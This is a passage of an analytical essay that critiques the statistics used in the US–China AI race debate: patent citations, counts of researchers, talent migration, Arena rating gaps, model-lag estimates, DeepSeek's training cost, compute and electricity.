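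The two sources appear to contradict each other about who learns from whom. According to Stanford HAI, American filings cite Chinese patents frequently, and Chinese filings cite American ones far less. The difference could arise because Stanford HAI describes the raw flow of citations, while Fang and colleagues adjusted for what was available to cite. For example, if American patents made 1,000 citations, 60 of them to Chinese patents, and Chinese patents made 100 citations, 40 of them to American patents, more citations would go from America to China than the other way. But American work would account for 40 per cent of the citations in Chinese patents, and Chinese work for 6 per cent of those in American patents.

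## How many AI researchers does each country have?

Around 2005, American politicians and executives often warned that China was producing 600,000 engineers a year and India 350,000, while the United States produced only 70,000. A team at Duke University checked these figures and found that they compared different qualifications. The American number covered only four-year degrees from accredited institutions, while the Chinese and Indian numbers also included three-year programmes and diplomas (Honawar, 2006, *Study*).

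The team then recounted all three countries on comparable definitions. Yee (2005), in *US 'Ahead in Producing Technologists'*, reported more than 750 new engineers per million people in the United States, 500 in China and 200 in India. With the populations of the time, those rates come to roughly 220,000 engineers in the United States, 220,000 in India and 650,000 in China. The Chinese total had barely changed, but the American one had tripled, evidently because the team now counted shorter courses there too. The United States was "ahead" only relative to population, since China still produced about three times as many engineers, rather than almost nine times as many as in the earlier count.

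The old figures stayed in use after the correction. In July 2006 Wadhwa, one of the study's leaders, wrote in *Engineering Gap?* that they were still "a common argument". In March 2008, more than two years after the recount, the university's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle (2008), still called them "commonly cited".

### Employees, experts and researchers

There is no agreed definition of an AI researcher, and estimates from 2017 and 2018 gave America anywhere from less than twice to more than twenty times as many as China.

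The best-known low estimate came from Tencent and the start-up database IT Juzi, which in 2017 counted 39,200 people in China and about 78,700 in the United States. Borak (2017), in *China or America*, called them "AI experts". Jeffrey Ding, in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, called them "AI researchers", although he explained in a footnote that Tencent's method focused on employees at AI companies. Such a count could include sales and accounting staff and presumably leaves out most academics.

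The same data listed 2,542 AI companies worldwide, 42 per cent of them American and 23 per cent Chinese. That is about 1,070 American companies with an average of 74 people each, and 585 Chinese companies with an average of 67. The two-to-one gap in talent therefore came mostly from the difference in the number of companies, and that count depended on the same judgments about what an AI company is that made the funding figures so unreliable.

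Element AI, a Canadian start-up, used a much stricter definition in 2018. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, the company searched LinkedIn for people who had earned PhDs since 2015 and found about 22,000 PhD-educated AI researchers worldwide. FactorDaily reports that 9,010 of them were in the United States (41 per cent) and 413 in China (2 per cent). On this count China had fewer AI researchers than Spain or Switzerland, which ought to have made readers suspicious. Element AI warned that biases in the data might skew the results, and few Chinese researchers had much reason to keep a profile on an American networking site.

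Definitions don't explain the whole difference, although "practitioner" is a broader category than "expert". LinkedIn's own 2017 count was broader than Tencent's and also put the United States far ahead, with 850,000 people to China's 50,000 (TechNode, 2017).

Tsinghua University's 2018 report is more useful because it used both a broad and a narrow definition of AI talent. Axios reported that China had just under 9 per cent of the world's AI talent and the United States nearly 14 per cent, but China had only a fifth as many top-level people as the United States.

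| Who counted | Who qualified | United States | China | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tsinghua, 2018 | AI talent in general | nearly 14% of world | just under 9% of world | about 1.6 to 1 |
| Tencent, 2017 | Employees of AI companies | 78,700 | 39,200 | 2 to 1 |
| Tsinghua, 2018 | Top AI talent | – | – | 5 to 1 |
| LinkedIn, 2017 | Members working in AI | 850,000 | 50,000 | 17 to 1 |
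| Element AI, 2018 | Recent PhDs on LinkedIn | 9,010 | 413 | 22 to 1 |

Counting experts instead of practitioners roughly tripled the gap in Tsinghua's data. The two highest ratios come from LinkedIn data, so the choice of database probably mattered even more than the definition.

LinkedIn also reported that 71.5 per cent of the American AI workers on its site had more than ten years' experience, compared with 38.7 per cent of the Chinese ones. This widened the American lead to 31 to 1 among experienced workers. But it would mean that 600,000 of the Americans had been working since before 2007, when few people had jobs in AI, so most of their experience must have been in something else.

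A single document could also contain very different totals. In December 2017, Tencent's research institute put the world's AI talent at up to 300,000 people. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the institute thought fewer than 1,000 of them could steer AI research.

### Where people studied and where they work

Lists of conference authors avoid some of these problems, because reviewers have already judged the work and the lists include researchers without LinkedIn profiles. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, based its counts on NeurIPS, perhaps the world's leading AI conference. *The Talent* examined the papers that the organisers chose for oral presentation, about 1 per cent of submissions. Few of the authors worked in China, but a significant number had studied there. Using the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) estimated that Chinese-born researchers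 did about 9 per cent of the most elite research and about 25 per cent of research in a wider tier.

For its Global AI Talent Tracker, MacroPolo sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference, which had accepted about a fifth of submissions. MacroPolo recorded where each author worked and where they took their first degree, a rough proxy for country of origin. It repeated the study with the 2022 conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results.

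| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | nearly half | 28% | 42% |

In 2019, 29 per cent of the 675 authors had taken their first degree in China and 20 per cent in the United States, while 11 per cent worked in China and 59 per cent in the United States. An analyst could therefore say that China led America, by counting where the authors had studied, or that it trailed, by counting where they worked. More than half of the authors who had studied in China were at American institutions.

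The American lead, counted by where researchers work, shrank from more than 5:1 to 1.5:1 in three years. The sample of 675 is too large for chance to explain a change of that size, but it covers only one conference and misses people whose employers don't let them publish. The second problem is growing, as the leading American companies now disclose less about their work.

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and worked in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. This is good evidence against a mass return to China, at least among people who had already settled in America. It doesn't show how many younger researchers never came to America, and Sheehan and Zhuang thought that more of them were staying in China.

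A headcount also treats all researchers as equally important. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who went home and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Losing him probably mattered more than a reader would guess from the 10 per cent figure.

China may since have taken the lead in where researchers work, too. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, and that Peking and Tsinghua universities top the ranking of institutions. If Carnegie China defines "elite" much as MacroPolo does, this continues the trend in the table.

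Counting everyone who publishes gives a much larger total. A report co-written by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization found that China's AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024, according to a summary on the Chinese business site TMTPost (zhangxinyue, 2025). The Chinese Academy of Sciences had 3,453 of these researchers, Tencent 992 and Alibaba 633. Counting people who publish favours institutions that expect their staff to do so, so the figures may be a poor guide to how many engineers the two companies employ on AI.

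### Half the world's AI researchers?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has made a talent statistic more famous than any of these studies. Dao Insights reported that in May 2025, while arguing against American limits on chip exports to China, he said that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese". *Nvidia's Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference* (Chon, 2025) reported that in October he told an audience in Washington that half of the world's AI researchers "come from China".

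The claim has at least three possible meanings. If it refers to where researchers come from, it fits MacroPolo's result for 2022, when nearly half of the sampled authors had a first degree from China. But the sample covers only authors at one selective conference, a small fraction of "the world's AI researchers". It also classifies them by first degree rather than nationality, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in California counts as American, and a naturalised American who studied at Tsinghua counts as Chinese.

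If Huang meant where researchers work, 50 per cent was far too high for 2022, when the share was 28 per cent. His figure may be closer to the truth now.

Huang could also have meant training. In July 2026 he offered a new version of the claim, saying that China may train more AI talent each year than all other countries combined, according to IT之家's *黄仁勋：中国AI注定崛起，原因只有一个* ("Jensen Huang: Chinese AI is destined to rise, for only one reason", 2026). This version is about new graduates, and China could lead in those for many years before it had half of all researchers.

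Huang used the number in two arguments that need different measures. He told the Washington audience that Chinese researchers had been a key source of recruits for Silicon Valley, and for that argument origin is the right measure. He also argued against export controls, saying that America could not hold Chinese researchers back. That argument depends on how many of them work in China, since the controls don't affect a Tsinghua graduate at Google. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, which gives Huang, its chief executive, a reason to prefer the larger number.

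### An 89 per cent fall in arrivals

In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent "in the last year alone".

The two percentages together imply that about half of the fall in arrivals came in the last year. If arrivals in 2017 were 100, an 89 per cent fall leaves 11. If those 11 remained after an 80 per cent fall in the last year, arrivals the year before were 11 ÷ 0.2, or 55. Arrivals therefore fell by 45 points over the first seven years and by 44 points in the last. The Next Web (2026) changed the meaning by writing that 80 per cent "of that decline" had occurred in the last year, which would put the year before at 82 instead of 55.

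So half of the famous drop depends on the newest year of data, which comes from Zeki, a British company. Zeki follows the careers of people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models, using information that they and their employers publish online. Stanford HAI describes the pool as 658,000 people in 21 countries, which don't include China.

That omission undermines another of the report's claims, that the United States "is still home to more AI talent than any other country". Zeki found 220,520 of these people in the United States and 50,460 in India, the runner-up, but a dataset without China can't show that the United States is ahead of China, or how many researchers chose to work in China instead. The term for these people also changes, as it did for Tencent's employees. They are "authors and inventors" in the chapter, "researchers and developers" in its summary, and "AI scholars"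 on Stanford HAI's website (2026).

Stanford HAI charts arrivals but gives exact values only for net flow (arrivals minus departures). America's net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These look like monthly averages over a year, because each country's value is a whole number divided by twelve. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025. A gain of 312 adds about 0.14 per cent to a pool of 220,520, so even if the gain stopped completely, the effect would take years to show up in the total.

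Late data may explain part of the latest drop. People often take months to update their profiles after changing jobs. Until they do, Zeki keeps them in their last known country, so an engineer who moved from Bangalore to Seattle in late 2025 may still count as living in India. The figure for the newest year will therefore tend to look too low. Zeki averages each series over 12 months, but this can't restore moves that nobody has recorded yet.

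Suppose that 60 per cent of the moves in 2025 had appeared when Zeki collected its data, and that the data for 2024 were complete. On the same scale, the true figure for 2025 would be about 18, not 11, and the fall from 2024 to 2025 would be 67 per cent instead of 80. Late updates could explain the whole drop only if four-fifths of the 2025 moves were missing, which is hard to believe.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. Stanford HAI found that departures were falling as well as arrivals. Missing updates would produce that pattern, but so would a general slowdown in migration. Zeki has also been too pessimistic before. In 2025, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*, the company reported that America had reached the "break even" point, with as many top people leaving as arriving. In the data that Zeki later supplied to Stanford, America's net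 flow stays positive from 2020 through 2025.

This might be a revision made as late profiles came in, but Zeki had also changed whom it counted. Its pool was 140,000 people in 2024, according to HRTech Cube, 800,000 in 2025, according to Quinn, and then 658,000 in the AI Index.

Zeki's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* also predicted that in 2025 the United States would stop being the destination of choice and India would become a "consumer" of talent. In the AI Index's figures for that year, the United States had the largest net gain of the 21 countries and India had the largest net loss.

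In another chapter of the same report, Stanford HAI uses LinkedIn data to put the American gain in 2025 at 1.2 people per 10,000 LinkedIn members. LinkedIn has well over 200 million American members, so the gain was at least 24,000 people, nearly 80 times Zeki's figure. LinkedIn's definition is much looser than Zeki's, since it includes anyone who lists two AI engineering skills or has ever held an AI job.

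Arrivals have probably fallen a long way, and Sheehan and Zhuang's evidence on Chinese researchers points in the same direction. But the 80 per cent figure is doubtful until Zeki publishes the 2025 figure again with another year of profile updates. The consulting firm BCG handled a similar problem well when it changed the method for its *Top Talent Tracker* (2026). It recalculated both 2024 and 2025 so that readers could compare the two years.

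### One safety researcher for every 300 others

People use counts of AI safety researchers to make a different argument, usually by citing a ratio: that the world puts far too little effort into making AI safe. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, compared about 300 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, with some 100,000 researchers who make AI more capable.

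Estimates of how many people work on AI safety depend on who is counted. In 2025, Stephen McAleese added up the staff of AI safety organisations on the forum LessWrong and estimated that about 600 people did technical work and 500 worked on policy and other non-technical subjects. A count based on organisations easily misses a professor who studies how image classifiers fail but doesn't call it safety, and it probably misses many Chinese groups. Counting everyone who wrote one of the AI Index's "responsible AI" papers, which include work on privacy, would give a much larger number, probably several thousand for 2025.

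The total number of AI researchers is even less certain. McAleese's 1,100 people working on AI safety amount to one for every 20 of Element AI's PhDs, one for every 270 people in Tencent's worldwide estimate and one for every 600 in Zeki's pool. The totals come from different years, but choosing a different one can change the ratio by a factor of thirty. Someone could make safety look neglected by comparing only full-time alignment researchers with everyone who works in AI, or well staffed by comparing everyone who has published on privacy with a few thousand elite scientists.

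A fairer ratio would count both groups the same way, for example as authors at the same conference or technical staff at the same companies. It would very likely still be low. Even 5,000 safety researchers would be less than 1 per cent of Zeki's pool, which leaves out China. But no ratio can show how many safety researchers would be enough, because that depends on how hard the problems are and whether more people would solve them faster.

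## Are model gaps, training costs and computing power better measures?

Some of these measures are better, because they describe AI systems or the machines that run them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could ask rival models the same question, and counts of papers, patents and researchers began to look like indirect evidence. Companies had also taken over most of the work and were publishing less about it. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to industry alone and one to academia alone.

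The number of notable models has also become a headline statistic. In 2025 the United States had 50 and China had 30. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, picks the models by hand, using criteria such as whether they advance the state of the art or attract many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list isn't a census. A count also gives every model the same weight. OpenAI had 19 models on the list and Anthropic had seven, yet an Anthropic model topped the best-known leaderboard in March 2026.

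The Next Web reported that China's count had doubled in a year, from 15 to 30, and that America's had grown more modestly. But Stanford HAI says that releases fell in every major region. The 15 was out of date because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. If China's count fell to 30 in 2025, the revised figure for 2024 must be more than 30, and the apparent doubling came from comparing the 2025 count with an outdated one for 2024.

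### A percentage without a zero

The most quoted model gap comes from Arena, a website where people type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model wins a vote against the other, leaving ties aside:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

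In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. Stanford HAI reported that the American model led by 2.7 per cent and that the gap between the countries had "effectively closed".

The 2.7 per cent is the 39-point difference divided by the lower rating, 1,464. That percentage has no useful meaning because the scale has no natural zero. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any predictions.

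| Change to every rating | American model | Chinese model | American model wins | "Gap" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 56% | 8.4% |
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 56% | 2.7% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 56% | 1.6% |

Stanford HAI reports the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3 per cent in the chapter's highlights and 3.4 per cent in its text. The first figure comes from dividing the lead by the higher rating, and the second from dividing it by the lower.

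A 56 per cent win rate is a small lead, but how small depends on how fast the ratings rise. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 thirteen months later, about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is roughly five months of progress. The same gap can be reported as "five months behind" or "2.7 per cent behind", which give readers rather different impressions.

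### Comparing 2023 with 2026

The Next Web wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 per cent, and put the gap for May 2023 at between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. The older numbers match gaps in test scores from the AI Index's 2025 edition, not Arena ratings. That edition put the American lead at the end of 2023 at 17.5 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 31.6 points on HumanEval, a programming test. The Next Web therefore got the month wrong, and it left out the smallest gap, 13.5 points on MMMU, a test that includes images.

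A percentage point on an exam is one more right answer in every hundred questions. It isn't comparable to a ratio of two ratings, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The 2025 edition reported that the American lead on exams had shrunk to 0.3 points on MMLU and 3.7 on HumanEval by the end of 2024. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since two models that both answer nearly every question correctly must have similar scores.

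A proper comparison on Arena also shows a large change. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023, while the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead means winning about 85 per cent of votes, compared with 56 per cent for the lead in 2026. Some of the early gap may reflect which models took part, because the leading Chinese entry was ChatGLM-6B, a small open-weight model that was not the best Chinese companies could build. Even so, the gap has narrowed too much for the change to be a quirk of the data.

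The gap's low point is harder to establish. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition puts DeepSeek's R1 model five points, or 0.4 per cent, behind the American leader in February 2025, while the previous edition put that month's gap at 1.7 per cent. The most likely reason for the difference is that the newer ratings adjust for style, since voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers.

### What people prefer and what models can do

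Arena measures preference, which isn't the same as ability. Many requests are ordinary ones that any good model handles well, so votes can split almost evenly between two models that would perform very differently on a week-long programming job. Stanford HAI also cites Singh and others, who argued that companies can privately test several versions of a model, and found that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests built from Arena's votes. In 2025, critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of its Llama 4 model to the leaderboards, which Meta disputed.

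Broader measures put the United States more clearly ahead. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that every leading model on the index since 2023 had been American. Stanford HAI, by contrast, wrote that American and Chinese models had "traded places at the top" several times since early 2025.

A company's own selection of tests is the least reliable evidence. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that when the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, its published results showed the model beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests. But an independent index ranked Kimi K3 third, behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

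### How many months behind?

Analysts increasingly express the gap as time. They take the follower's score, find the first leading model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases. This avoids the problem of the missing zero, and most people find a month easier to picture than a rating point.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied the method to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He used the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models") describes the index as an estimate using item response theory, a technique from school examinations that calculates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. The technique lets analysts compare models from different years that were given different tests.

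The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Raschka put Kimi about three months behind. But the lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, even though Kimi gets no worse, so the result depends a good deal on the date of the calculation.

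Raschka compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. People often treat the two comparisons as the same because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi.

Other analysts have used different tests:

- Cybersecurity: Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, matched GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the closed models of six to seven months before.
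- Length of task: Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a job, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can do jobs about 1.74 times as long.
- Private tests: *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares nine tests that anyone can look up with eight whose questions are secret.

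The security company Recorded Future had earlier estimated the gap between the two countries in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), using ratings like Arena's, other tests and experts' opinions.

| Estimate | Who is behind whom | Kind of test | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | Chinese behind American | Ratings, tests, expert opinion | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese behind American | Many tests combined | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
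| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open behind closed | Many tests combined | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open behind closed | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open behind closed | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open behind closed | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open behind closed | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
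| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open (Chinese) behind best closed | Many tests combined | 3 months |

Every estimate puts China or the open-weight models behind, and none gives an average lag of a year or more. These estimates agree more closely than the funding and talent figures ever did. The most informative difference among them is between public and private tests. Developers can train on questions that are already online, by accident or on purpose, so the private tests are probably fairer, and the gap on them is roughly twice as large.

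Estimates for single models are less certain than the averages. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Epoch AI gives Kimi's score a range from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put Kimi behind OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old, while a score at the top would put it ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, then six weeks old. The true uncertainty about the lag must be smaller than this, because the same tests produce all the scores and some errors will push them in the same direction. Even so, the data are not nearly precise enough to support a lag quoted to the day.

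The matching rule also slightly favours the follower. Kimi K2.6 was "five months behind" Gemini 3 Pro, even though it hadn't equalled that model's score of 153.5.

### Models nobody can test

All these estimates use release dates, but companies have models before they release them. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. In between, DeepSeek's R1 came within five points of the best American model on Arena. R1 nearly matched o1, the best model the public could use at the time, but OpenAI had already shown o3's results.

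Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. The measured gap is therefore right only if American and Chinese companies wait equally long between finishing a model and releasing it. If an American company waits four months and a Chinese company waits one, a measured gap of three months is a real gap of six.

Barry's estimate has the same weakness, and it may be worse there because a company has an extra reason to hold back a model that is good at hacking. But public release dates are the right ones to use for someone worried about what criminals can download, since unreleased models aren't available to them.

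### The $5.6 million model

The most famous cost figure in the debate, $5.576 million, is associated with DeepSeek's R1 but refers to the training of DeepSeek-V3, the earlier model on which the company built R1. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek said that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. It calculated the cost by assuming that renting a chip cost $2 an hour.

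According to the same passage, the sum covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, methods and data. DeepSeek based the sum on the price of renting chips, not on what it had paid for equipment. Buying the 2,048 chips listed in the report would have cost about $61 million at a plausible price of $30,000 each. The calculation also left out salaries.

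These exclusions were reasonable in a technical paper, where engineers want to know how efficient a training run was. News coverage mostly dropped them in January 2025, after R1 came out. CNBC reported that DeepSeek claimed to have developed its model in two months for under $6 million, although developing a model involves much more than training it. The BBC compared the $6 million with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested for GPT-4. Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value, the largest such loss in American history according to Recorded Future, and President Trump called the news a wake-up call.

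Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a better comparison that month. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by a factor of about four each year. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an equally good model would have cost about $9 million ten months later. DeepSeek was somewhat cheaper than that, which is impressive, but nowhere near a hundred times cheaper. Amodei was a competitor who wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play DeepSeek down. Whatever his motives, his argument requires trusting him only on Sonnet's training cost and the rate at which costs were falling.

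V3 was also less advanced than its reputation after R1 suggests. On another Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches it with Claude 3 Opus, which is 9.8 months older, the widest gap in his data. Latecomers can usually do things cheaply because they know what works.

In a Nature paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again for computing alone. Calling R1 a $294,000 rival to ChatGPT would be even more misleading than the original claim, because that figure leaves out the cost of training V3.

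The $5.6 million figure therefore looks sound as the rental cost of one training run, but it doesn't measure what it takes to found a company that makes such models. In April 2026, The Next Web was still writing that DeepSeek had matched "Silicon Valley's best with a fraction of the resources". DeepSeek did use few chips for one run, but the training cost is a poor guide to the resources of the whole company.

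### One data centre from above

Compute is an input indicator, like funding, but analysts can check it against physical evidence. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and reaches its estimate in several steps.

Cottier and Bye began with satellite photographs of the roofs. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units show how much power a building can use. Four buildings had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing hardware. Plumes of vapour and blurred fans suggested that some of the buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then used Epoch AI's data on Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would have been available to fill the three buildings already in use, arriving at about 105,000 of Huawei's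 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

Finally, they converted the chips into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or software quality, so two sites with the same total may do different amounts of useful work.

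Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Their central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If their figure for Colossus 2 is held fixed, the range is 3 to 12 per cent of its capacity. Unlike most of the numbers in this debate, this estimate supports the same conclusion across its whole range.

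But Horinger is only one of China's data centres. Cottier and Bye think that two others probably match or slightly exceed it, and a country with many middling data centres could have more computing power in total than one with a single very large one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production to estimate that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That ratio of seven to one is half the ratio between the two sites compared earlier.

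Smuggling is the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, which is 12 per cent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports worldwide. This agrees with the customs estimate, which is reassuring, though Epoch AI supplied the data for both. If the highest smuggling estimate is right, China's share would be about 17 per cent. A count by location also misses any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

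Comparisons between companies need more care. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But both are young firms, and Alibaba or ByteDance would have been a fairer comparison for a leading American company. The gap would presumably have been smaller.

### 5,427 data centres

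A much cruder statistic, the number of data centres, reached the press more easily. According to Stanford HAI, the United States has 5,427 data centres and China has 449, a ratio of about 12 to one. Stanford HAI warned that the count doesn't capture the centres' size, computing capacity or use. The Next Web repeated the American figure without the warning.

The warning matters because the ranking also puts Germany, with 529 data centres, and Britain, with 523, ahead of China, though neither is thought to be ahead of it in AI. Most data centres do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites, and a rented floor of email servers counts as much as Colossus 2. The source is also a commercial directory that may well list Chinese sites less thoroughly.

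The data centre buildings in the northern zone of the Horinger campus have nearly the same design as the others but few cooling units. Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips, though a count of buildings would have included them.

By coincidence, the ratio of 12 to one falls between the compute estimates of seven to one and 14 to one. This is slightly unfortunate, because it makes a bad measure look reliable.

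### Electricity and the missing chips

China leads the United States on electricity, reversing the usual ranking. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. It called the difference an "electron gap" and urged America to build 100 gigawatts a year. The phrase caught on, and a Straits Times report on China's expansion of its power supply, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026), used it.

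Both numbers are for maximum output, and almost two-thirds of China's new capacity was solar. If a solar plant averages 15 per cent of its maximum output, 277 gigawatts of panels supply about 42 gigawatts. Much of the American capacity was solar too, so the ratio of more than eight to one may be more reliable than the totals. OpenAI also had a clear interest, because it needed enormous amounts of power and wanted the government's help getting it.

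The larger problem is that very little of this electricity goes to AI. Stanford HAI estimates that all the AI data centres in the world could draw 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. China added more than 14 times that much capacity in 2024 alone, mostly to supply factories, homes and vehicles and to replace coal. The four AI buildings at Horinger account for 0.286 gigawatts, or one part in 1,500 of what China added that year.

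A shortage of electricity limits AI only where there are chips waiting to use it. China has enough power but too few chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The United States may instead have more chips than it can power. OpenAI's comparison is therefore a reasonable warning about what could slow American companies, but weak evidence that China is ahead or soon will be.

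### Which measure for which question?

A country can have a seventh of its rival's compute and still be only months behind, because computing power and the gap between models depend on different things. In an extreme example, Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 86 times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out six and a half months later. The two models score nearly the same on Epoch AI's index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot needed far less compute to reach nearly the same score later.

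The gap in months is the most reliable measure of how good each country's best public model is, particularly when it comes from private tests and covers several releases. An Arena rating is a fair guide to which chatbot people like. The 2.7 per cent figure is not a guide to anything, and journalists could quote the 56 per cent figure instead without losing anything.

Computing power is better evidence of how much AI a country can use. A good model is of limited value to an economy or an army that can't run enough copies of it, and companies need spare chips to try new ideas. The American lead in computing power is large, and no plausible error in the estimates would erase it. A single published training cost can show that a method is efficient, but comparing companies would require their full research budgets, which neither side discloses.

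## Why did the narrative survive when its figures were corrected?

The narrative survived mainly because it had never depended on the figures. The people who warned of a race in 2017 were reacting to China's stated ambitions, which didn't change when its start-up funding fell. Figures made the warnings more vivid and gave officials and companies something to cite when asking for money. When one figure was corrected, people could pick another or make the case without one.

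### The warnings came first

Eric Schmidt gave his speech a few months after the State Council published its plan in July 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at almost any mental task.) One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

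CB Insights published its 48 per cent figure only in February 2018, so the figure can't explain these warnings. The figure's later reversal did little to weaken the story. On 30 October 2019 ABI Research announced that American start-ups were back in the lead. Five days later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), the government panel that Schmidt chaired, released an interim report that mentioned China more than 50 times (Fortune, 2019).

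Talk of competition in AI predates even the White House's count of deep-learning papers, which came out in October 2016. In the three outlets that CSET searched, the share of AI articles describing a competition had already peaked in 2015. The White House count is still one early figure that fits the theory that numbers built the story, because it came out nine months before the Chinese plan and may well have primed some officials.

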